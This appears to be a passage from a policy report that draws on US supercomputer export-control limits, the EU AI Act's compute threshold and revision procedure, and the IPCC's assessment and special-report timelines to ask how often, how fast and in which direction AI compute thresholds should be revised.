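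The report to Congress gave selected examples of military uses. However, GAO learned from Defense Department data that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the department's computing needs, which suggests that the computers released from control were quite capable. The Defense officials who prepared the report said they had chosen the threshold based on the market and what the administration thought it could control, and that military applications had not driven the choice.

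The State Department conceded gaps in the study but maintained that a better one would have reached the same conclusion, because clustering had already made the controls unworkable. GAO answered with a Defense Department analysis from October 2001, which found that a cluster could not match a purpose-built machine. GAO's position was a little awkward, because in 2000 it had cited clusters to argue that the limit was too weak to matter, and in 2002 it cited the difficulty of running them to argue that the limit still mattered. These arguments can both be true, since a cluster may be good enough for some weapons work and too clumsy for the rest. The right limit would then depend on which work was at issue, and nobody had analyzed that.

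*President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) repeated GAO's earlier criticism. The Defense Department replied that a complete assessment was impractical because military applications were so numerous and computing changed so fast. GAO pointed out that the administration had never told Congress this or asked for relief from the requirement. Still, the department's reply has some merit. Probably no department could have assessed every possible use before each change on a six-month cycle, as the law required, and the departments responded to the requirement by writing thin reports.

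GAO's findings also came too late to affect the decisions they concerned. Its report on the 190,000 limit appeared on 2 August 2002, five months after exporters had begun using the limit. Reviewing a limit after it takes effect has the advantage of causing no delay, but here it meant that a limit based on a false market forecast took effect and stayed in place for four years.

### Replacing the unit of measurement

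A Stanford study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned had concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export control, and GAO reported in 2000 that government experts and industry agreed. No one had a ready substitute, and the Commerce Secretary told GAO in 2002 that replacing MTOPS would need a change in statute. A wider review of computer controls was under way that year, but Defense officials said it had no deadline or formal terms of reference.

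*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (formerly the Bureau of Export Administration), describes two flaws in the old formula. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap consumer chips could by then do very fast for video and sound, and so overstated those chips' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also failed to distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which are specialised to apply one instruction to long rows of numbers and mattered more for national security.

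The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on long, high-precision numbers and multiplies the result by a weight:

adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × speed (vector processors) or 0.3 × speed (all others)

The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), where a teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. Because the weight depends on the type of machine, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 teraflops and any other machine above 2.5. The bureau calls the weight of 0.3 for non-vector machines a rough approximation of how the two kinds of machine compared over a range of applications.

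The change took more than ten years from the Stanford study, but it moved faster once the government had its formula. The Departments of Defense and Energy ran tests in 2004. In April 2005, the United States proposed the limit to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates export controls by consensus, and the group agreed in December. The President reported to Congress on 3 February 2006, and the rule took effect on 24 April, a year after the international proposal and about two years after the technical work began.

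This was slower than the unilateral changes but, unlike them, it kept the partners together. When the United States loosened its limits in 1993, it chose 2,000 MTOPS for a joint arrangement with Japan, but Japan protested and went only to 1,500. By 2002 the gap was much wider, with the US limit at 190,000 MTOPS and the other Wassenaar members still at 28,000. State Department officials worried that acting alone would make later agreements harder. The gap gave exporters a commercial advantage, but a similar gap in AI thresholds would be a loophole, since developers could train in whichever country had the laxer threshold.

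AI regulators should expect trouble with units too, because expert advice on which operations to count is already changing. An EU or treaty process would repeat the American mistake if it could change the threshold quickly but needed new legislation to change what the threshold measures.

### The EU threshold and the power to change it

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer above the threshold may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

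The Commission can change the number without a new law, by adopting a delegated act, which is a kind of secondary legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware, but sets no timetable. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the governments sit. Either can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. They can block the act but not rewrite it. If neither objects, the act enters into force once the period ends, or earlier if both say they have no objection.

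The legally required wait before a threshold can be revised is therefore short. Before and after 2000, Congress allowed itself about three months, or six at most, to object, and a revision could proceed if it did not. With a halving time of eight months and a tolerated drift of a factor of 4, a six-month objection period would use more than a third of the 16 months available, which is a burden but still workable. Preparing the revision takes additional time, and the record there is less encouraging.

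Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, that the Commission would brief governments on its plans at the European AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

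Seven months after the planned briefing, there was still no commitment. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and governments had urged an update and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. He described a choice between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules. Predictability matters because developers plan large training runs long in advance, which is hard to do when the threshold may change every few months.

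Meanwhile, the EU did amend the Act through the much more demanding process of full legislation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its main changes delay the rules on high-risk AI systems, ban systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and reduce paperwork for smaller companies. None of them concerns the compute threshold. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists seven milestones between 2025 and 2028, none of which is a new threshold. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, apparently with the threshold that negotiators had agreed in December 2023.

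That makes the evidence behind the threshold about 32 months old on the first day of enforcement. With a halving time of eight months, the drift is a factor of 16. The Commission had a fast procedure and governments were asking it to act, so the objection period cannot explain the lapse. The power to revise a threshold quickly has little effect unless someone is required to use it by a set date.

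### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

Most research on algorithmic efficiency implies that a compute threshold should fall over time. France and Germany wanted it raised so that local firms would be spared the extra duties. The same facts support both raising and lowering the threshold, so this is not a dispute between science and industry.

GPT-4, then the most advanced model in the world, was the first model known to have passed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP when it came out in March 2023. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models from a good many companies. Many of these figures are estimates, because developers rarely publish their training compute.

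Suppose that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, near the low end of what Epoch AI has measured, and that the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every eight months. After 32 months:

- a threshold that stays in the same place relative to the largest runs has risen 40-fold, from 10^25 to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP;
- a threshold that still catches the capability of a 10^25 model from 2023 has fallen 16-fold, to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

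The same assumptions produce two answers that differ by a factor of more than 600. The 10^25 threshold is too low for the first purpose and too high for the second.

Whether the compute threshold should rise depends on the law's purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Read literally, that standard rises as models improve, which favours raising the threshold. But the class exists because of the harm such models might do, and a model that could help somebody make a weapon does not become safer because a stronger one has appeared. It may become safer if defences have improved or if years of use have shown that the feared harm does not happen, but showing that takes evidence about risk rather than about compute.

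Officials only ever raised the American export limit, because they had given up on keeping a fixed level of computing power away from China or Russia. They set the limit at the level where computers were still scarce enough to control, whatever the machines below it could do. An AI regulator who raises a threshold because too many firms have crossed it is reasoning in the same way. That can be sensible, as a small agency can only look closely at a few models, but the threshold then depends on how many models the agency can review rather than on how dangerous they are. GAO's complaint about the export limit was essentially that the administration had stopped basing it on danger without telling Congress.

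A review body could report both numbers with their uncertainty, but governments would have to decide which one their rule is for. Better data would not settle that choice. Until governments made it, a panel of scientists would be arguing about the direction of change before its size.

### How often to revise

The usual recommendation is to review compute thresholds every year. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) advises reviewing them at least that often. California included an annual review in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, which covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, the state's Department of Technology must assess recent developments and recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which developers the law covers.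 It must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them.

The department only recommends, however, and the legislature has to change the law. New California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so advice delivered at the start of 2027 would usually apply from the start of 2028. An annual review then has a delay of at least 12 months and a revision interval of 12. Just before each replacement the threshold would rest on evidence two years old, and at a halving time of eight months the drift would reach 8. If the department could set the number itself within four months, the same annual schedule would keep the drift to 4. (Lawmakers can act faster with a two-thirds vote, but it would be rash to count on one every year.)

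A fixed date still requires someone to at least review the threshold, which the EU's procedure does not. It suits the reasons for revision on Heim and Koessler's list that develop slowly, such as cheaper chips and growing evidence that a class of models is harmless. A sudden jump in efficiency would also require a power to review the threshold early.

The draft treaty that MIRI published in 2025 goes furthest in taking the decision away from legislatures. It would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and let the technical body it creates change the limits as algorithms improve, so that states would not have to renegotiate the text each time. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals adjusts its limits in a comparable way. Under a treaty that bans training above a threshold, efficiency gains would nearly always be a reason to lower the threshold, and each such revision would outlaw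 training that had been legal. Governments would be giving that power to experts whose evidence they had not approved. After the episodes with Japan and Wassenaar, it is hard to assume that all governments would follow a limit they had no part in setting.

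## The length of the IPCC's full assessment cycles

The IPCC has finished six assessment cycles, and each took longer than the one before. The dates in the table come from Carbon Brief's April 2026 *Q&A* on the current dispute. Each cycle is divided into the time before and after the session where governments agreed on the reports' due dates.

| Cycle | Opening session | Schedule agreed | Synthesis report | Months to agree the schedule | Months from then to the synthesis report | Total months |
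|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nov 1988 | Jun 1989 | Aug 1990 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Second | Feb 1992 | Jun 1993 | Dec 1995 | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| Third | Sep 1997 | Oct 1998 | Sep 2001 | 13 | 35 | 48 |
| Fourth | Apr 2002 | Nov 2003 | Nov 2007 | 19 | 48 | 67 |
| Fifth | Apr 2008 | Oct 2009 | Nov 2014 | 18 | 61 | 79 |
| Sixth | Oct 2015 | Sep 2017 | Mar 2023 | 23 | 66 | 89 |

Most of the increase in cycle length came from writing and reviewing the reports once the schedule was agreed, which took 14 months at first and later 66. Agreeing the schedule also came to take somewhat longer.

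The total overstates how much longer governments have had to wait for an update. The IPCC left 18 months between its first and second cycles and 21 between its second and third, but it has since started each new cycle within a year of finishing the last. The gap between synthesis reports therefore grew more slowly than the cycles did, from 64 months to 69, 74, 84 and then 100. This gap is the IPCC's closest equivalent to a revision interval, and it has always been longer than five years.

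### Why the cycles grew longer

The IPCC worked fast on its first assessment, but that was a much smaller undertaking. About 200 scientists reviewed the 1990 report on the physical science, compared with 1,891 expert reviewers for the same working group's report in the sixth cycle. The IPCC also had far less published research to assess in 1990 and no special reports to prepare alongside the main ones.

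The first assessment lacked most of today's rules. Scientists outside the author teams reviewed the drafts, but the IPCC adopted its present procedures for preparing reports only in 1999, during the third cycle. Those procedures introduced review editors, who check that authors have dealt properly with the comments. After the three working group reports are reviewed and approved, governments also approve the summary of the synthesis report line by line, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) describes.

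The working group reports are also released further apart than they used to be. In each of the first three cycles, all three came out within about two months of one another. In the sixth, the last came out eight months after the first. Spacing them out gives governments more time for each, but it delays the synthesis report, which has to come after all three.

The IPCC attributes the length of the sixth cycle to the Covid-19 pandemic and an unprecedented number of reports, including three special reports. Both must have added time, but they can't explain the trend toward longer cycles. The fifth cycle took 79 months without a pandemic, and the increase from the fifth cycle to the sixth (10 months) was smaller than the two previous increases (19 and 12 months).

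A new body that reviewed compute thresholds might well match the 21 months of the IPCC's first assessment, since it too would start with a small literature and few established procedures. But planning to stay that fast would be unwise. The IPCC later slowed down mostly because its success brought more research to assess, more people who wanted a say in the result, and more requests for reports.

### The dispute over the seventh cycle

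The seventh cycle, AR7, opened in July 2023. By December 2026, 41 months later, governments still had not agreed on due dates for its three working group reports. In the slowest earlier cycle, they reached agreement in 23 months. Countries used to routinely follow the advice of the scientists in charge, according to the Norwegian news article *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* (Øvrebø, 2026).

The trouble began at the first working session, in Istanbul in January 2024. Governments fixed the end of the cycle there, with a synthesis report due in late 2029, and asked the Bureau to propose a month for each of the reports that come before it. They have failed to agree on those months ever since. The IPCC's *Progress with the Timeline of the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2026), a record by its secretariat, follows the talks from there:

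- In Sofia, in the summer of 2024, delegates ran out of time.
- In Hangzhou, in February 2025, they agreed the chapter outlines of all three reports but split between two schedules.
- In Lima, that October, the scientists who lead the working groups offered a compromise with longer reviews, and it failed too.
- In Bangkok, in March 2026, the schedule was not on the agenda at all, so delegates first argued about whether to add it. They then set up a group to advise on how to make progress.

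The Bangkok group could not agree on a way forward either.

Governments had faced two rival schedules until the sixth attempt, in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Delegates there came up with seven schedules and cut them to four, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that leans towards the side that wants a slower schedule. The last column of the table shows how many of the reports would be ready for COP33, the UN climate summit of November 2028.

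| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III | Ready for COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

The first option is the compromise from Lima, and the third has the dates that Saudi Arabia and India had asked for. Governments disagree about when the reports on impacts and on limiting climate change should come out, but nobody seriously disputes the date of the physical science report. The options for the last report are at most ten months apart, and governments have now spent almost three years on the dispute.

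Governments did not reach a deal on the IPCC's major review in Addis Ababa. The meeting ran past its planned end, and the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended it after many delegations from the least developed countries and small island states had to leave (Varadhan, 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*). Governments had also failed to agree on a budget, which left the IPCC in what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting called a "serious funding crisis".

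The session resumed online on 1 December and ended early on 4 December with a budget for 2027. Governments again postponed the decision on the schedule, this time to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC announced in a press release that work could continue on all the planned reports. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs Working Group I, called the release "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions. Carbon Brief also heard that the decision only covers work up to the next session and defers other milestones of the cycle.

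The postponement may have partly decided which schedule the IPCC follows. In April 2026, Skea said that the rival schedules start to diverge during 2027, when they put author meetings and reviews on different dates, and that publication by the end of 2028 would need a decision before the end of 2026. No decision will be made by then. Some governments had wanted all three reports even earlier, by June 2028, but by October 2026 that already no longer looked feasible, according to a paper prepared for Skea.

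### The case for finishing before the stocktake

The dispute stems from the global stocktake, a review every five years of the world's progress towards the goals of the Paris Agreement. Its results inform countries' next climate targets, and the treaty requires governments to use the best available science. The second stocktake ends at COP33, and many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by then.

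The first stocktake, which ended in 2023, gives them a good argument. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that the sixth cycle's reports were a critical part of it. IPCC authors attended the discussions and answered countries that played down how far their pledges fell short. Without the new reports, Hare expects other sources of "so-called science" to fill the gap. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, is less worried. Governments submitted plenty of other material to the first stocktake, including yearly reports from the UN Environment Programme, and could do so again.

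Even under the faster schedules, some reports would arrive too late for the technical part of the stocktake, which runs from June 2027 to June 2028. Under the first option, only the physical science report would be ready in time, and governments would receive the others in the final months of political negotiation. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the UN climate secretariat, warns that some countries would then dismiss those reports as too long to absorb in the time left.

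### The case for more time

India, Kenya, Russia, Saudi Arabia and China have resisted the 2028 deadline. They argue mainly that it would give scientists and officials in poorer countries too little time to take part. This argument applies at three points in the process.

Scientists have to publish before the report's cutoff date, and researchers in poorer countries often take longer to get papers into journals. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's contact point for the IPCC, said the current plan does not give developing countries enough time to conduct research and publish it. The Third World Network reported that India asked "Who will produce literature?" in Hangzhou, because some of the agreed chapters needed research that did not exist yet and the first drafts were due the following year.

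Overlapping reviews could also strain countries with few climate scientists. Under the plan discussed in Hangzhou, outside experts would start reviewing the first draft of the Working Group I report in August 2026, Working Group II's in October and Working Group III's in November. If each review lasts the usual eight weeks, the last two would overlap by about a month, and the same people may be needed for both. Government reviews raise the same problem for small ministries, and Saudi Arabia asked for gaps of at least two months between them. The scientists who lead the working groups answered that they had overlapped the reviews on purpose, so that experts could see both drafts at once. This helps reviewers who have time to compare the drafts, but not those who are too busy to review either.

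Finally, governments have to approve the summaries. The first option has three approval sessions in five months. Each session occupies a delegation for days, in a year when the same officials are preparing for the climate summit.

The group favoring a slower schedule also objects to the deadline. Saudi Arabia argued that the IPCC has a broader purpose than informing the stocktake and should not compress its work to fit an outside timetable. The IPCC's rules only partly support this argument, because they require the Panel to coordinate its sessions with related international meetings as far as possible.

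Whether the faster schedule is compressed depends on which cycle it is compared with. Luxembourg argued in Hangzhou that the right comparison was the fifth cycle, because the pandemic had delayed the sixth, and that the proposed timetable was not rushed by that standard. Carbon Brief's dates don't quite support this. In the fifth cycle, the last working group report came out 72 months after the opening session, while the schedule Luxembourg defended would have taken about 60. The slower side's preferred option would take 72 months, the same as the fifth cycle, and the Lima compromise would take 62, one more than the fourth cycle.

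Bomzan calls the time available unprecedentedly short, at under three years from the selection of authors in August 2025 to the end of the technical part of the stocktake. The first assessment took less time than that from start to finish, though under conditions that no longer exist. The Lima compromise would give the last report's authors 37 months, close to the three years that the InterAcademy Partnership tells them to expect. Saint Kitts and Nevis made another fair point for the faster schedule, that AR7 includes fewer special reports than the sixth cycle did. Both schedules fall within what the IPCC has managed before, so it is hard to call either unreasonable.

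Poorer countries are on both sides, which also weakens the argument from inclusion. The least developed countries and the small island states have some of the smallest delegations and research budgets, yet as groups they want the reports in 2028. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists them beside the developed countries. In Vanuatu's view, countries would lack information they need for the negotiations if the reports arrived after the stocktake. These governments seem to think that timely reports justify a hurried review, while Kenya does not, and an outsider can hardly say that one of them has misjudged its own interests.

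### The charge of deliberate delay

Some governments think the talk of inclusion is a pretext for delay. After the Bangkok session, France expressed deep concern over "attempts to arbitrarily slow down and postpone the publication schedule". A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries kept delaying the reports. Three delegates at Hangzhou told Climate Home News that China and some other better-off developing countries seemed keen to keep the reports out of the stocktake because the findings would add to the pressure on them to cut emissions.

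The accused governments reject this. India told the Addis Ababa session that its position came from "profound concerns" about whether scientists in developing countries could take part meaningfully. Saudi Arabia said that the political priorities of a select group were driving the faster schedule at the expense of developing countries. Russia argued that the extra months would do little harm to the reports, because few authors would leave and little of the literature would go out of date.

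De Pryck thinks there is clearly obstruction and that some countries have an interest in late reports, but that the comments on inclusion are also legitimate. That seems right, and the public record doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. The Lima compromise would have lengthened the reviews, as the slower group had asked, and still finished before COP33, but the group turned it down. This is only weak evidence of motive, because a government might have rejected the compromise either to miss the stocktake or because it honestly thought a month or two of extra time was too little.

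The dispute has made the process somewhat less inclusive, because each extra round of talks about giving poorer countries more time burdens those countries most. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* reported that the Hangzhou session ran more than 30 hours over and that many small delegations had to leave before the final decisions. Around 100 of the 195 member countries attended the talks in Bangkok.

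### How consensus over the schedule causes delay

Because the Panel agrees schedules and budgets by consensus, a government that objects can hold up a report without disputing any of its findings.

Attempts to delay a report through its schedule are harder to guard against than attempts to weaken its findings. In an approval session, a government that wants to change a sentence has to argue with authors who can cite the underlying chapters. But a request for eight more weeks of review contradicts no evidence, and a government that wants to delay the report can word its request the same way as one with good reasons.

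The IPCC has limited the harm by continuing to work without a schedule. Governments approved money and author meetings one year at a time, and drafting went on. In April 2026, Skea said the dispute had not held up the science. But this approach works only while governments agree on the budget, and they failed to agree for a few weeks in the autumn of 2026.

Delays would be more serious for a compute threshold. With a halving time of eight months, a ten-month postponement multiplies the drift by 2.4, which alone exceeds a tolerated drift of 2. Postponement would also favour whoever prefers the existing threshold. If new evidence pointed to a lower one, a government whose developers trained models just below the current limit could ask for a longer review without challenging the evidence. It could perhaps ask on behalf of countries with few AI researchers, and those countries might well agree.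 If the evidence pointed to a higher threshold, governments that wanted strict rules could do the same.

Governments can agree on dates most easily before they know whom those dates will favour. The Paris Agreement set a global stocktake every five years, so governments never had to negotiate whether to hold the second one in 2028. The IPCC has no such rule for its reports. In 2017 the Panel noticed that its cycles did not line up with the stocktakes and considered three options: a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with an update in the middle, or the usual seven-year cycle with special reports timed for each stocktake. The group it set up to choose among them deadlocked.

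A treaty on compute thresholds could set the review dates in its text, so that governments would need consensus only to change the schedule. Fixed dates wouldn't give anyone more time to publish or comment, so the treaty would have to address Kenya's objection another way. It could set a minimum length for reviews and fund the staff that smaller countries need to make use of that time.

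## The Special Report on 1.5°C, step by step

Governments set the due date for the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of global warming before the report had an outline. At the Paris climate conference in December 2015, they set a goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to hold it to 1.5°C. In the same decision, they invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on the emission cuts needed to stay within that limit. The Panel approved the report in October 2018.

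### The calendar

Thelma Krug, the IPCC vice-chair who led the planning, gave the Panel a timetable in *Outline of the Special Report on the impacts of global warming* (2016), and the IPCC kept to almost all of it. The table uses the actual dates of the reviews and the approval session, and Krug's planned dates for choosing the authors and holding their meetings.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | The Paris conference invites the IPCC to write the report |
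| 11–13 April 2016 | The Panel accepts |
| 15–18 August 2016 | A scoping meeting in Geneva drafts an outline |
| 20 October 2016 | The Panel agrees the outline |
| 31 October–27 November 2016 | Governments and observers nominate authors |
| 29 January 2017 | Selection of authors |
| 6–12 March 2017 | First author meeting |
| 5–11 June 2017 | Second author meeting |
| 31 July–24 September 2017 | Experts review the first draft |
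| 23–29 October 2017 | Third author meeting |
| 8 January–25 February 2018 | Experts and governments review the second draft |
| 9–15 April 2018 | Fourth author meeting |
| 4 June–29 July 2018 | Governments comment on the summary |
| 1–6 October 2018 | Approval session |

The report took 34 months from the invitation, 30 from the Panel's acceptance and 24 from the agreement on the outline. The authors had 19 months from their first meeting to the end of the approval session.

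Much of the first ten months was spent waiting for the Panel to meet. Four months passed between the Paris conference and the session that accepted the invitation, and two more between the scoping meeting and the session that agreed on the outline. In between, the IPCC received 589 nominations for the scoping meeting and chose 86 experts, about half of them from developing countries, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–20 October 2016* (2016).

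The experts at the scoping meeting had agreed unanimously on an outline with six chapters. Many governments wanted something shorter and more focused, partly because time was short. Saudi Arabia and Russia wanted to accept the outline as it stood, and Saudi Arabia warned that reopening it might leave the Panel with no agreement by the end of the week. Saint Lucia worried that a comparison with 2°C would draw attention away from the effects of 1.5°C. After three days of revisions, the Panel settled on five chapters totaling up to 225 pages, and cut the summary for policymakers from 15–20 pages to ten.

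Krug's paper put the governments' limit for the chapter on impacts at 60 pages, but the version that the IPCC released in October 2018 had 246, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* (2018). The looser layout of a manuscript accounts for only part of the difference.

### Where the 24 months went

Measured from the agreement on the outline, the time divides up as follows.

| Period | Weeks |
|---|---|
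| Finding authors, up to their first meeting | 20 |
| Writing the first draft | 21 |
| First review | 8 |
| Writing the second draft | 15 |
| Second review | 7 |
| Writing the final draft | 14 |
| Government comments on the summary | 8 |
| Revising the summary and waiting for the session | 9 |
| Approval session | 1 |

The three reviews took 23 weeks, less than a quarter of the total and one week more than the minimum under the IPCC's rules. Writing took 50 weeks, including the time spent answering reviewers' comments. Finding the authors and bringing them together took almost as long as the reviews.

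The second review was a week shorter than the eight weeks that the rules require unless the Panel decides otherwise. Krug's timetable scheduled the full eight weeks from 1 January 2018, but the IPCC opened the review on 8 January and kept the original closing date. It is unclear whether the Panel agreed to this. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summaries of the 2016 and 2017 sessions mention no decision, but they could have left out a small change. In June 2018, the IPCC (2018) described both reviews as in line with its procedures. The shorter period was not routine, because a UK government notice to reviewers shows that the second review of the IPCC's next special report, on land, ran for eight weeks over Christmas and New Year.

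The missing week probably did little harm. According to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, more than 500 experts and government representatives took part, and they sent about twice as many comments as reviewers had sent on the first draft. But the count leaves out anyone who needed another week to reply, and officials in small ministries are the most likely to have needed it.

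### The scale of the work

A press release from the IPCC (2018) counts 91 authors and review editors from 40 countries, helped by 133 contributing authors who supplied material on particular points. Of the 91, 14 coordinated chapters, 60 were lead authors and 17 were review editors. They cited more than 6,000 publications and received 42,001 comments:

- 12,895 on the first draft;
- 25,476 on the second draft;
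- 3,630 on the final draft of the summary.

On the first two drafts, the special report's 91 authors had about 420 comments each to answer, compared with about 320 for each Working Group I author in the same cycle. They also had 19 months to write the report, while a full report takes about three years.

The report was cheap by the standards of international bodies, mainly because its authors were unpaid. Krug budgeted 870,000 Swiss francs for it, mostly to bring authors from developing countries and former communist economies to the meetings. Hoesung Lee, then the IPCC's chair, said at the approval session that it had invested $2 million in the report and that various countries had covered additional costs.

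### The approval session

More than 500 people from over 130 countries met in Incheon, South Korea, on 1 October 2018, with five days to go through the summary line by line. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018), governments had prepared their positions on the draft of 4 June, but the authors had since revised it in response to written comments, and delegates received the new version only on the evening before the meeting. The session began with an objection from Saudi Arabia, supported by Tanzania, Egypt, Pakistan, India, Mali and Bolivia, and delegates agreed to work from a version with the changes marked.

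The authors had read the comments and improved the text, as the review intended. But a government with few experts can't easily prepare a new position overnight. The session came nine weeks after comments closed, so an earlier release might have been possible, although the authors first had to deal with more than 3,600 comments.

Several of the disputes came from the climate negotiations rather than the science. Delegates argued through Friday night and into Saturday about whether the summary should mention the Paris Agreement. The co-chairs eventually turned to the rules for proceeding without consensus, and Saudi Arabia and Egypt had their reservations recorded in the report of the meeting. This allowed governments to finish the summary without full agreement, whereas their dispute over the AR7 timetable has remained unresolved for almost three years.

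The session finished on the Saturday afternoon, 22 hours late, Bose (2018) reported for the Third World Network in *New IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C adopted*. A day's overrun is trivial against 24 months, but it matters more to small delegations, which may have nobody to take over after a night without sleep.

The United States did not block the report, but at the closing session its delegation said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings, and that approving the summary did not mean endorsing its key messages. It also repeated that the country intended to leave the Paris Agreement. According to Bose, its reasons for withholding endorsement included that governments had not negotiated the underlying chapters line by line and that the literature on the impacts of 1.5°C was limited.

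Bose describes the United States delegation as very vocal throughout the week. In its written comments on the final draft, which the IPCC (2019) later published, it asked for a statement of the total uncertainty in the results and for comparisons between model predictions and observed changes. During the session it wanted the summary to give the shares of nuclear power, gas and renewables in the energy mix, not just renewables.

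The United States disowned the findings on the day it approved them. De Pryck's argument about ownership suggests that approval makes it awkward for a government to dismiss findings later, but any such awkwardness was not enough here. Still, the United States did not block the summary, which went to the next climate conference with its approval even though it rejected the policy the summary was meant to inform. A body reviewing compute thresholds could hope that a reluctant government would likewise approve its evidence, but it should not expect that approval to bring acceptance of a new threshold.

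### Whether two years is typical

The Panel decided on four special reports at the same session in April 2016, three for the sixth cycle and one, on cities, for the seventh.

| Special report | Outline agreed | Approved | Months from the Panel's decision | Months from the outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | October 2016 | October 2018 | 30 | 24 |
| Land | March 2017 | August 2019 | 40 | 28 |
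| Oceans and ice | March 2017 | September 2019 | 41 | 30 |
| Cities | Summer 2024 | March 2027 (planned) | 131 | about 31 |

The Special Report on 1.5°C took two years from its outline, the fastest of the four reports; 28 to 31 months is more normal. The 131 months for the cities report are misleading because nobody was meant to be working on it for most of that time.

Several steps took longer for the cities report than for the 1.5°C report. Delegates went through its outline in detail over several days in Sofia, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Inside the IPCC 61st Plenary Meeting*. The working groups' Bureaus chose the authors in December 2024, according to the UK government's *IPCC Special Report on Climate Change and Cities Second Order Draft*. The authors first met in Osaka in March 2025, about seven months after the outline, compared with less than five months for the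 1.5°C report. They then had about seven months to write the first draft, compared with about five, and 21 weeks to write the second, compared with 15.

The reviews of the two reports were almost the same length. The cities report had two eight-week reviews, the second from 8 May to 3 July 2026, according to the UK government's *IPCC Special Report on Climate Change and Cities Second Order Draft* (2026). The IPCC saved most of the time on the 1.5°C report before the first review, by bringing the authors together sooner and giving them less time to write the first draft.

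### What made the speed possible

The treaty request probably mattered most. Only the 1.5°C report had a due date set outside the IPCC, and the Panel put it first, agreeing its outline five months before those for land and oceans. When the Panel accepted the invitation in April 2016, it also scheduled the session that would consider the finished report for September 2018. Governments therefore settled the end date before anyone had written an outline or knew the findings. They could still argue about what to include, but anyone who wanted a longer report had to explain how it would be finished on time.

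It also helped that the governments asking for the report were largely the same ones that would have to approve it. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia and Russia argued for accepting the outline without further debate, noting that the choice of 1.5°C had been a political decision by the climate convention.

Having one question kept the literature manageable. The report cites about 6,000 publications, less than half as many as Working Group I's full report. But the Panel broadened the question by adding sustainable development and poverty to the subject the Paris conference gave it. Debra Roberts, a co-chair of Working Group II, told the approval session that the chapter on sustainable development went "over and above" the original invitation. With a narrower outline, the authors might have finished sooner or had more time for the rest.

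The three working groups had never written a report together before. Joint leadership let one team cover the physics, the impacts and the ways of cutting emissions, so a single report could answer a question that crosses the IPCC's usual divisions. It needed one summary and one approval session instead of the four in a full assessment. Joint leadership does not explain why this report was faster than other special reports, since all three working groups also took part in the reports on land and cities. A review of compute thresholds would also have to cross fields, combining measurements of algorithmic efficiency with evidence about what the models can do and how much harm could follow.

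### The literature written for the report

When governments asked for the report, scientists had done little research on 1.5°C of warming. Piers Forster, who became a lead author, wrote at the end of the Paris talks that climate scientists "were caught napping". Most had regarded even 2°C as a nearly impossible target and had mostly studied hotter futures. A rush of research followed, and by 2018 Carbon Brief had found about 70 peer-reviewed studies on how impacts differ between 1.5°C, 2°C and higher levels of warming.

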